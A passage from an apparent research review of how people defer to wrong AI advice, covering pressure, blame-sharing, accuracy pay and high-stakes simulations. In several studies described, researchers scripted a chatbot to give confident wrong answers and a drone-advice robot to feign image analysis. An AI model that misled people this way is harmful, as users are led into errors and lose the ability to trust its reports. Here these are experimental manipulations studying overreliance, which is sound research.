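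Another way to study k is to ask people directly about pressure. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had crowd workers in Japan predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed-daters wanted to meet again. Participants answered first, then saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, and could change their answer. Afterwards they rated how much pressure they had felt from the AI, from 0 to 6. The average rating was between 1.1 and 1.6 in all nine groups. Participants who felt more pressure switched to the AI's answer significantly more often in only one group, which saw five AIs predict reoffending. Those who rated the AI as more intelligent switched significantly more often in two groups. With 18 correlations, about one would be significant by chance, so this is weak evidence for either kind of influence. The low ratings do suggest that most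 people felt only mild discomfort at disagreeing.

Stakes may matter little when the person and the AI are nearly equally accurate, as they were in these tasks. Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw advice, and each AI was right 70% of the time, which makes p about 0.43 in the model. A person with k = −1 would keep her own answer until the stake passed about 7, compared with 2.2 on the hard task above.

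Lee and colleagues found more conformity to AI than to humans, the reverse of the preference in Zhong's first study. They showed 354 Korean adults four opinions with identical numbers, labeled with either ordinary Korean names or the names and logos of AI services. Participants also conformed more to opinions they rated as credible. Zhong's participants were given each adviser's accuracy, whereas Lee's had to judge credibility for themselves, and some may have assumed that an AI is better at counting shapes in a picture, which would be informational influence. People who reported more social exclusion conformed less to the AI opinions, but exclusion had no detectable relationship with conformity to humans. This counts somewhat against the idea that people go along with an AI to belong, though Lee and colleagues measured exclusion with a questionnaire rather than inducing it.

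Some influences are hard to assign to a single term. Giving reasons made the AI voice more persuasive in Venerina and colleagues' moral dilemmas, perhaps by raising q. But the researchers also suggest that a system that explains itself may seem more human, and so be harder to contradict.

### Sharing responsibility

People may also take advice to share responsibility for a possible mistake. In *Taking Advice* (1997), researchers trained people to different levels on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then offered them advice from other people. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. The researchers concluded that these judges were sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious. However, they inferred that motive from how much advice the judges took, and judges who were just trying harder to be right on important questions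 might also take more advice.

This motive doesn't belong in k, because the value of sharing blame rises with the stake. Suppose that a mistake costs S if the person followed advice, but (1 + b)S if she overrode it, where b is the extra blame for having gone her own way. She now follows when

(q(1 + b) − p)S + k > 0

If she has a 60% chance of being right and the AI has a 40% chance, and being wrong alone is twice as bad as being wrong with the AI (b = 1), the bracket becomes 0.8 − 0.6, which is positive. She will then follow advice she thinks is probably wrong, and a higher stake gives her more reason to. On the easy task, this would happen only if b exceeded about 11. The wish to share blame should therefore matter most in close calls, where a reviewer can defend either answer.

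El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, tested for this kind of shelter-seeking in a gambling task, with 125 people in one experiment and 496 in another. Before each round, participants chose whether to pick a lottery alone or cast one vote in a group of five. The worse their result when playing alone, the more likely they were to join the group for the next round. But participants in a group were also more likely to leave it after a bad result, so part of the effect may just be a habit of switching after a loss. About half the participants almost always made the same choice, whatever happened. The experiments also concern regret over small sums in groups of people, so they are only indirect evidence about a reviewer's fear of blame.

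People may find it harder to share blame with an AI than with another person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, without saying which member was at fault. In the first of four studies, 302 participants imagined being one of the two members. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a person. The gap was 7 to 14 points across the studies, and it also appeared when participants judged somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to the belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When a decision-maker had followed advice, slightly more responsibility shifted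 to a human adviser than to an AI, by two to three points.

If so, b should be smaller for an AI's advice than for a colleague's. Neither comparison measures b, though, because b depends on how much more blame a person gets for wrongly overriding advice than for wrongly following the same advice. A bank could hold the loan officer responsible in both cases and still treat her more harshly for the override, because the file would contain the system's warning.

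Responsibility can also make people stick with their own decision. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants mostly rejected the idea that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and one who was predicting reoffending wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility". With a single AI adviser, people switched to its answer in 33% of disagreements about reoffending and 54% of disagreements about income. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the greater self-reliance to the high stakes of the reoffending task. The two tasks also differ in subject and in the information participants saw, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stakes.

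## Paying people for accuracy

Experimenters can isolate the effect of payment by giving everyone the same task and advice and changing only what a right answer earns. Few researchers had done this with AI advice until recently, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) still called the effect of incentives in this area "largely unexplored". In the main experiments, online participants could earn between 1 and 50 cents for each right answer. Higher pay usually made them follow wrong advice less often, but they still followed a good deal of it.

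### A bonus for solving mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose cost-benefit framework predicts this effect, tested this prediction with 114 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. The experiment used only the team's hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Half of the participants saw the AI's proposed path highlighted. Participants earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

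The two bonuses justified very different amounts of checking. The team's usual pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. The AI was right on roughly 80% of the mazes, so a participant who checked every suggestion perfectly could raise her chance of a bonus by about 20 percentage points. At 50 cents a maze, that increase is worth 10 cents, or half a minute's pay. At 1 cent a maze, it is worth a fifth of a cent, or less than a second's pay. Nobody can trace a path through such a maze in a second, so a participant who cared only about money had no reason to check at the lower bonus.

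Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.41 to 1.46. This estimate appears to be in log odds, which would mean the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents. For example, if participants followed 60% of wrong suggestions at 1 cent, they would follow about 37% at 50 cents.

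Highlighting the path, which made mistakes easier to see, had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by fifty. It lowered overreliance by 2.47 on the same scale in the same experiment. In a small exploratory study without bonuses, the team coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version followed no wrong suggestions.

Every participant in the bonus experiment worked at both rates, 1 cent and 50 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge a sum of money by comparing it with other sums. Some of the difference may therefore have come from people slacking off at 1 cent rather than trying harder at 50. A group with no bonus would have helped to separate these effects, but the experiment didn't include one. A reviewer on a steady salary doesn't experience this contrast between rates, so paying her more could have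 a smaller effect. The team's predictions also concerned only wrong suggestions, so the result doesn't show whether participants rejected more of the right ones when the bonus was high.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also tested a bonus for accuracy, but found no drop in overreliance. Raters judged items alone or with AI assistance, and some could earn the bonus. On items the AI had got wrong, raters working alone were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it (p = 0.049), so the bonus seems to have made them try harder. But even with the bonus, raters who also saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgment did significantly worse on those items than raters working alone, and their overall accuracy didn't improve. Perhaps extra effort helps more reliably with solving a maze than with judging a written argument, which may still look convincing on a second reading.

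### Payment together with feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help on each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

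The first study had 359 participants and did not pay them for accuracy. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they received a wrong answer they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help them think.

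Their third study tested whether this would change if participants had more reason to be right. For each correct answer, 238 people on Prolific earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery. They also learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. Another 212 people received neither payment for accuracy nor feedback. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem, which measured their unaided ability.

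| Outcome | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode a wrong answer after asking for help | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Overrode a right answer after asking for help | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the problem when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the problem when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the problem without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

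The first two rows show that participants with payment and feedback rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones, so they became more selective rather than just more distrustful.

The last three rows are less encouraging, because payment and feedback also made people much better at solving problems alone. Accuracy was 11.7 points lower with a chatbot set to be wrong than with no chatbot, and this gap grew to 18.7 points when people received payment and feedback. The wider gap could be due to chance, since each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the damage from wrong advice relative to what people could have achieved alone. Among participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the difference in accuracy between problems with right and wrong advice shrank only from about 50 points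 to about 44.

Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't show what either would do alone. In the model of following and overriding advice, payment probably raises the stake S, while feedback changes what people believe about p, their chance of being right when they disagree with the AI. A participant who follows the chatbot and immediately learns that her answer was wrong might override it more often afterwards, even if nobody paid her. An experiment with two more groups, one with only payment and one with only feedback, could separate these effects. Separating them matters for applying the result, because reviewers of loans or medical scans rarely learn straight away whether they were right.

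Participants' confidence suggests that feedback mattered. They rated their confidence in each answer before learning whether it was right, and their ratings were about equally high whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. People who don't suspect a mistake may see no reason to look for one, even when they are paid well for right answers.

### Paying people to admit they don't know

Most advice experiments require participants to give an answer, but a careful reviewer sometimes has to admit that she doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer any question. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model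 would probably invent an answer.

In two initial studies that didn't pay for accuracy, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask an AI for advice declined 6% and 3%. The researchers then added payment for accuracy in Studies 2 to 4, which had 812, 843 and 853 participants. In each study, half of the participants had AI advice and half didn't, and half of each group had money at stake. Those participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and won or lost nothing for saying "I don't know". They could win up to 60 cents, a large sum compared with the base pay of £0.30.

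The advice came from three answers per question that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, had generated in advance. Participants in Studies 2 and 3 saw an answer only if they asked for one, while those in Study 4 saw one automatically. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without money at stake, then with it.

| Study | AI advice | Requests out of six | "I don't know" | Right answers |
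|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | – | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| 2 | On request | 5.44 → 4.93 | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| 3 | None | – | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| 3 | On request | 5.27 → 4.53 | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| 4 | None | – | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| 4 | Automatic | – | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Without money at stake, participants with AI advice scored about what they would have by copying every answer. That would have been at most about 11%, because only two of the 18 prepared answers named a colour that the researchers' marking key accepts. With money at stake, participants asked for advice less often and gave more right answers. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so their improvement must have come from rejecting it more often.

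In Studies 3 and 4, payment raised accuracy only among participants with AI advice. This makes sense if participants without advice were already doing their best, since a 10-cent payment can't help someone remember the turtle's colour if they never noticed it. The result also suggests that few participants looked up the answers elsewhere, because those without AI advice could have done that too. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone did. In Study 2, payment also raised accuracy among people without AI advice, by about 6 points, so some of them may have searched online or thought harder.

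Participants with AI advice still answered far too many questions. Under the payment rule, answering is profitable on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and anyone who said "I don't know" to all six questions would have lost nothing. With money at stake in Study 3, participants with advice answered 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, and declined the rest. That comes to an average loss of about 36 cents per participant, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI advice.

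Confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest why they kept answering. When money was at stake, participants without AI advice rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 73.5 for those who could ask for it. If these ratings are roughly like probabilities, people who could ask for advice expected to earn more by answering than by declining. A higher stake can't correct a mistaken belief that the AI is reliable unless it also makes people check the AI's advice.

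#### Repeating the incentive before each question

In Study 2, the researchers explained the payment rule only once, at the start, and some participants may have forgotten it or given it little attention. In Study 3, they reminded participants at every question. There, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by about 9 percentage points without AI advice and 6 points with it. In Study 2, the corresponding increases were about 4 points and less than half a point, and neither was statistically significant.

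However, the researchers also stopped asking participants how confident they were, because they suspected that the question encouraged guessing. Among people with neither AI advice nor money at stake, the rate of "I don't know" answers rose from 17% to 32%, although these people saw no reminders in either study. Dropping the confidence question may explain that rise, and it may also have made people more responsive to payment. To isolate the effect of the reminders, an experimenter would have to assign them at random within one study.

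The reminders had no clear effect on how much people used the AI. Payment reduced requests for advice by 0.50 out of six in Study 2 and by 0.74 in Study 3, and the difference between these reductions could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy among people with AI advice was no larger in Study 3 than in Study 2. Forgetting about the incentive is therefore not a good explanation for why so much of the reliance on wrong advice persisted when people were paid for accuracy.

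#### The prediction that failed

Before each of these studies, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction, which here is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (rise due to payment with AI advice) − (rise due to payment without AI advice)

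The researchers expected a negative interaction between payment and AI advice in their effects on people's willingness to decline. The estimates were about −3 percentage points in Studies 2 and 3 and +1 in Study 4, none statistically significant (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78). The researchers concluded that payment and AI advice acted largely independently.

The data don't rule out the prediction, though. Weighting the three estimates by their precision gives a combined interaction of about −2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +2. Without AI advice, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by only 4 to 9 points, so AI advice could have removed a large part of that effect without the studies detecting it.

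The result also depends on whether the comparison uses differences or ratios. In Study 3, payment more than quadrupled the rate of "I don't know" answers among people with AI advice, from 1.7% to 7.8%, but multiplied it by only about 1.3 among people without it. Measured as a ratio, the effect of payment was larger when AI advice was available, the opposite of the prediction. But the 7.8% rate was still far below the 41% among paid participants without AI advice.

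Payment improved accuracy more with AI advice than without it. The difference was about 6 points in Study 3 (p = 0.026) and 7 points in Study 4 (p = 0.011), but it was small and not significant in Study 2. These analyses were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. Still, the same pattern appeared in two large samples, and it fits the idea that payment mostly changed what people did with bad advice.

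### How much of the advice's pull remained

One way to measure the influence of wrong advice is to compare the accuracy of people who receive it with that of people who don't. In Marcoccia's Study 4, participants with AI advice were right 20 percentage points less often than those without it when no money was at stake. With money at stake, the gap was 13 points, so payment removed about a third of it. Payment removed a similar share in Study 3 but less than a tenth in Study 2. With money at stake, the gap in willingness to say "I don't know" hardly changed in Study 4 and grew slightly in Studies 2 and 3.

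In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people followed 80% of the wrong answers they received when they had neither payment nor feedback, and 58% when they had both, a reduction of a little more than a quarter. In Franzen and Mader's experiment in Bern, where the pressure came from other people, paying one franc per right answer also reduced wrong answers by about a quarter. The two experiments used different measures and tasks, so the similar reductions may be a coincidence. But in both, payment reduced the influence of wrong advice while leaving most of it in place.

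Payment may be more useful than these figures suggest if it helps people tell good advice from bad, but there is little evidence that it does. Marcoccia's participants almost never saw good advice, so they would have done well to ignore all of it. Shaw and Nave included good advice and found that people followed more of it when given both payment and feedback, but they can't separate the two effects. An experiment that varied only payment and separately reported how often people overrode right and wrong advice would show whether payment improves judgment or just makes people more suspicious.

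### What small sums can show about consequences for others

Small payments can show that overreliance is partly a choice. A ten-cent payment can't improve anyone's memory of a film, so participants who did better when paid probably had some useful knowledge they would otherwise have ignored. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly conclude that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to do so. The improvement with payment gives some reason to hope that reminding reviewers of the consequences could also help.

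Paying a participant for accuracy raises her personal stake without changing her perceived impact. She can work hard for a bonus while believing that nobody will use her answers. Johnson's experiment can't separate the effects of personal stake and perceived impact, because it raised the payment and added the illness story together.

The size of the effect also can't be extrapolated to much higher stakes, because each of these experiments compared only two levels of payment. Even if 10 cents reduces overreliance a little, a risk to a patient's life may not reduce it a lot. Misplaced trust in the AI, or anxiety about a serious mistake, could stop the effect from growing with the stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger sums or a threat to people's reputations would have a larger effect than their small payments.

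Participants in the maze study could win a bonus but not lose money, whereas harm to others is a loss. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people weigh gains and losses differently, and they caution that their findings may not apply to high-stakes decisions such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Marcoccia's participants could lose money, but losing 10 cents is not much like being responsible for someone else's injury.

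These experiments also leave out blame. A participant who gives a wrong answer loses the same amount whether she copied it from the AI or thought of it herself, so the payment gives her no reason to follow the AI in order to share blame. Experiments that pay only for accuracy may therefore overstate how much more willing people become to override advice when a mistake would harm someone else.

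## When the decision concerns danger or harm to others

Losing a ten-cent bonus is far less serious than harming a patient, so some researchers have tried to make participants feel that a wrong answer could injure or kill someone. In most of these experiments, participants readily followed bad advice, which suggests that serious consequences don't reliably make people more independent. However, only a few of the researchers varied how serious the decision was, and only their results can show how seriousness affects reliance.

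### More effort without better judgment

Johnson did change it, in the experiment with the invented bone disease. A creature had the disease if its "X-ray" showed at least two of the symptoms that participants had studied beforehand. The advice came from a real image classifier, which was right on about 90% of images like those in its training set. Johnson showed the classifier creatures in more varied positions, where its accuracy fell to about 69%. Participants saw 40 images, and the classifier was wrong on 12 of them.

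Johnson predicted that people with more at stake would diagnose more accurately, follow less wrong advice, take longer and trust the AI less. Only the prediction about time was right. The raised-stakes group spent longer on each image when they had the AI's advice (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation). They were no more accurate, and the two groups had the same median trust rating. The raised-stakes group also followed more wrong advice (r = 0.27). With groups of this size, a randomly chosen member of the raised-stakes group would follow more wrong advice than a randomly chosen member of the other group about two times in three, compared with one time in two if stakes made no difference.

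The bonus rules make this result more surprising, because the raised-stakes participants followed more wrong advice even though they had less to gain from copying the AI. The AI was right on 70% of the images. A low-stakes participant who copied every answer would have expected about two-thirds of the £1.50 bonus, but a raised-stakes participant who did the same would have earned no bonus, because hers ran out at 75% accuracy.

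The sample was small, though, with 24 people in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group. An effect of r = 0.27 in 52 people is borderline significant, and overreliance was the only one of three performance measures on which the groups differed. The difference would probably not have been significant after a correction for testing three measures. The two groups also rated the diagnosis as about equally important, so they may not have felt very differently about the stakes. The experiment is weak evidence that higher stakes increase overreliance. Johnson had predicted a decrease without specifying its size, and the experiment is better evidence against a large decrease, because overreliance was higher in the high-stakes group.

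The results for disagreements suggest why the extra time helped so little. When low-stakes participants' own diagnoses differed from the AI's, they typically switched to the AI's answer 61% of the time if it was right and 58% of the time if it was wrong. In the raised-stakes group, both figures were 67%. Neither group could usefully tell good advice from bad, and the raised-stakes group switched slightly more often. In Johnson's terms, median self-reliance was 0.42 in the low-stakes group and 0.33 in the raised-stakes group (p = 0.054). Each participant saw only 12 cases of wrong advice, so the gap amounts to about one image per person.

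Johnson also found that, in the low-stakes group, spending one standard deviation longer on an image was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09). The interaction between time and stakes had an odds ratio of 0.32, so the odds ratio for time in the raised-stakes group was about 1 (3.09 × 0.32). On these estimates, extra time made almost no difference in that group, although Johnson describes its participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

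The link between time and deference may not be causal, because Johnson assigned the stakes but not how long participants took to decide. People take longer on images that confuse them. If the raised-stakes participants spent their extra time mostly on the hardest images, their slow decisions would often end in deference even if thinking longer did not cause it.

### Deference when lives seem to be at stake

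In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard whether a robot agreed, then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot claimed to be analysing the images, but it agreed in half of the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right.

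The researchers tried to make the decision feel grave. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. They also learned that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so they couldn't avoid harm by never firing. In interviews and questionnaires, participants said they took the task seriously. In the online experiment, this is partly because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't say so.

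| Outcome | 135 students in the laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identification was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification was right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

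The laboratory participants were about as accurate as chance after the robot disagreed, and the online participants did worse. Sitting near a physical robot rather than seeing a projection of it made no detectable difference among the students. In the online experiment, people changed their minds nearly as often when a machine gave its verdict only in a text box (65.1%) as when a talking humanoid gave it (67.9%).

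People seem to have deferred mostly because of informational influence, meaning they took the robot's answer as evidence about what was correct. Students who changed their answers had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85.

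The robot had said that it could make mistakes, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have concluded it was faulty once it had disagreed half of the time. But six disagreements in 12 rounds were not a clear warning. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect to disagree with it in about 35% of rounds, or four out of 12, so six would not look very odd, especially since nobody learned which answers were right. She would put her chance of being right when they disagreed at only about 31%, so she would have good reason to give way. Her real chance was 72%, because the robot's answers were unrelated to the truth.

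Everyone in these experiments saw the same pictures and faced the same imagined deaths. The results therefore show that people deferred even when the stakes were high, but not whether high stakes made them defer more or less. A group that matched the same photographs and symbols as a simple memory game might have changed their answers 40% of the time, or 80%. Without such a group, the results aren't evidence that high stakes increase overreliance.

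One comparison within the experiments comes closer to testing this. Participants changed their minds more readily after identifying enemies than after identifying allies, so they were somewhat harder to move towards killing than away from it. The odds of changing an identification were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "ally", and the odds of going against it when deciding whether to fire were more than twice as high. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Some of the difference may be reluctance to fire whatever the robot advised, since the calculation includes rounds in which the robot agreed with the participant. The tick that marked enemies and the tilde that marked allies may also not have been equally easy to remember.

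#### Cadets and a war dilemma

Military cadets, unlike students and online workers, have some training for such choices. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US cadets who had worked with an assistant in command exercises for three months. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. They chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million deaths).

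After each cadet made a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The same assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice. Cadets with a robot assistant changed their first answer about as often as those with a human one (49% and 48%), but a difference of 25 percentage points could go undetected in groups this small.

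Many cadets explained their choices with the reason contained in the advice, first that fewer people would die and later that civilians are innocent. At most 8% of the explanations said anything like "just following orders", and some cadets advised by a robot wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals. A reason can persuade someone who has little respect for its source, as with the AI voice that gave reasons in Venerina and colleagues' dilemmas.

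The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they had another chance to think. All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order. The second pointed back towards their original preferences, which may be why it changed so many answers. Like the drone experiments, the study kept the stakes the same for everyone.

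#### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, made participants feel that they were in danger themselves, whereas the imagined victims in the drone and war experiments were other people. Each participant first saw how a robot behaved in an ordinary task. Fire alarms then sounded, artificial smoke appeared, and every participant chose to follow the robot's directions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette as saying that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not everyone. The researchers concluded that rescue robots must either work perfectly or make it clear when they are malfunctioning.

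Participants may have followed the robot less because of the danger than because they had no alternative. A person in a smoky building has little time to check directions. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in real emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. A participant whose only guide is a robot has no crowd to follow, but might ignore the same robot in a busy office. Since every participant experienced the emergency, the experiment can't show how many would have followed the robot down the same corridor without one.

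Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, concludes more broadly that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. Wagner worked on both the evacuation study and the drone experiments, so the agreement between their results is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

### When somebody else pays for bad advice

Participants in a drone simulation know that nobody will die. Experiments with money can involve real harm to another person, although the amounts are small. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that people followed AI advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and often hurt third parties too.

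*Overtrust in Algorithms*, an earlier paper by Schreck and colleagues (2023), describes a game designed to study this kind of reliance. One player receives some money and either keeps it all or gives it all to a partner. If the player gives it away, the amount triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. Players change partners every round. In one round, the first player receives advice based on the new partner's past decisions, supposedly from either an AI or an expert. The advice comes only once, so players have no experience of it that would justify trusting it over their own judgment.

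Suppose the first player has 10 euros and the partner would return half of what he receives. If she hands over the money, each ends up with 15 euros. If the advice wrongly warns her that the partner is greedy and she keeps the money, she ends up with 10 and the partner with nothing. The bad advice costs her 5 euros and the partner 15. A player who thinks only about her own money will see 5 euros at stake, although the two players together stand to lose 20.

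Many automated recommendations similarly put most of the harm from a mistake on someone other than the person who follows them. A loan officer who follows a wrong recommendation to refuse credit may lose the bank a little profit, while the applicant loses a house. But people who follow advice that harms a third party may not have considered that harm, and a player may never have thought about her partner. To test whether players consider the partner, experimenters could replace the partner with a computer program that loses nothing and see whether players follow the same advice more often.

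### Raising and lowering the danger

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have occasionally varied the danger directly. In a virtual-reality experiment, 65 people repaired transmitters on another planet, sometimes half a metre above the ground and sometimes 70 metres. For each fault, they had to diagnose the atmosphere, choose a coating to protect a ramp from it, and then walk out along the ramp to reach the fault. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who didn't hurry back fell for a second and a half before the scene faded out.

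An automated aid gave 34 of the participants a complete diagnosis. They could accept it at once, but their instructions were to check it against instrument readings. The other 31 had an aid that only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to check readings anyway. People with the complete diagnosis checked more readings at 70 metres than near the ground, but at both heights they checked fewer than the other group.

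These participants rated the high ramp as much riskier, so they clearly felt the difference in stakes, unlike Johnson's two groups. That feeling weakened between the first and last blocks of trials, even though the ramp was just as high. A reviewer who makes serious decisions every day might get used to them in the same way. Participants said they trusted the aid about equally at both heights. Higher risk therefore seems to have made them check more without lowering their trust in the aid, as the cost-benefit account of checking predicts.

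The aid was never wrong, however, so the experiment shows that danger increases checking but not that it helps people catch mistakes. The participants were also protecting themselves, and people might check a high ramp less carefully if a stranger were going to use it.

Older experiments mostly used cover stories or inconvenience to create stakes, and their results are mixed. Perkins and colleagues (2010) told people about hazards on a driving route and found that they relied less on an automated route planner when the risk was high. In a military navigation task, Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that participants tended to favour an automated tool over a human adviser when the chance of attack was high. But the human gave no reasons, and in the high-risk condition his route always conflicted with the record of past attacks, so participants may simply have been avoiding bad advice. Sato and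 colleagues (2020) warned one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did poorly, and found no overall effect on performance or trust.

Chancey and colleagues (2017) used a similar threat of unpaid extra time and found that people's trust in an automated system helped to explain whether they complied with it, but only when they faced the threat. One interpretation is that people with nothing at stake follow even a system they distrust, because checking is a nuisance, but act more on their beliefs when mistakes have consequences. If so, higher stakes would protect people who rightly distrust a system but put those who trust it too much at greater risk. That second group would include Holbrook's participants, who thought the robot was better at the task than they were. *Trusting under risk* (Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler, 2024) has since compared AI and human decision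 support in risky situations.

### Difficulty and the chance to check

Liel and Zalmanson's crowd workers followed wrong advice less often when they thought the consequences were greater, while Johnson's participants followed it slightly more often. Johnson suggests that the creatures were so complex that people doubted their own judgment, and that they therefore deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because sharing the decision made them feel less responsible. The difference fits the idea that higher stakes make people favour whichever answer seems more likely to be right. Crowd workers could see that the AI had mislabelled a photograph, whereas Johnson's participants could rarely be sure that it had misread an X-ray.

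Difficulty alone may be too simple an explanation, though. The virtual-reality task took a long tutorial and several practice trials to learn, yet people responded to danger by checking more. In that task, two to four readings were enough to determine the diagnosis, so extra effort was certain to help. Johnson's participants also made more effort, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the drone task, participants could not bring back a symbol that had vanished, however hard they tried.

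| Task | Could more effort settle the answer? | Effect of more serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling images (Liel and Zalmanson) | Yes, with a proper look | Less conformity to wrong advice |
| Diagnosing an atmosphere in virtual reality | Yes, by taking readings | More checking |
| Diagnosing creatures (Johnson) | Apparently not for most participants | Slightly more overreliance |
| Recalling a symbol (Holbrook and colleagues) | No | Not tested |
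| Choosing whom to save (Tossell and colleagues) | No agreed answer exists | Not tested |
| Leaving a smoky building (Robinette and colleagues) | Hardly, in the time available | Not tested |

The three tasks with results fit the idea that stakes help when checking can settle the question. But the tasks also differ in other ways, any of which might explain the results equally well. The virtual-reality participants feared a fall, Johnson's participants had a bonus and an imaginary patient to consider, and the crowd workers believed their labels would have some real use. Johnson proposed the difficulty explanation after seeing the data, and the experiment can't test it because all participants in that experiment worked at the same level of difficulty.

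A direct test would use easy and hard versions of one task, with mild and grave consequences for each, and the same pay for everyone. Johnson's software could produce the images, because it lets experimenters control how complex and ambiguous the creatures are. If the explanation is right, a deadly disease should reduce overreliance on the easy images and increase it on the hard ones. The experimenters would need about 50 people in each group, roughly twice as many as Johnson had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Johnson reported. They would also need to include plenty of correct advice to see whether people rejected more of that too.

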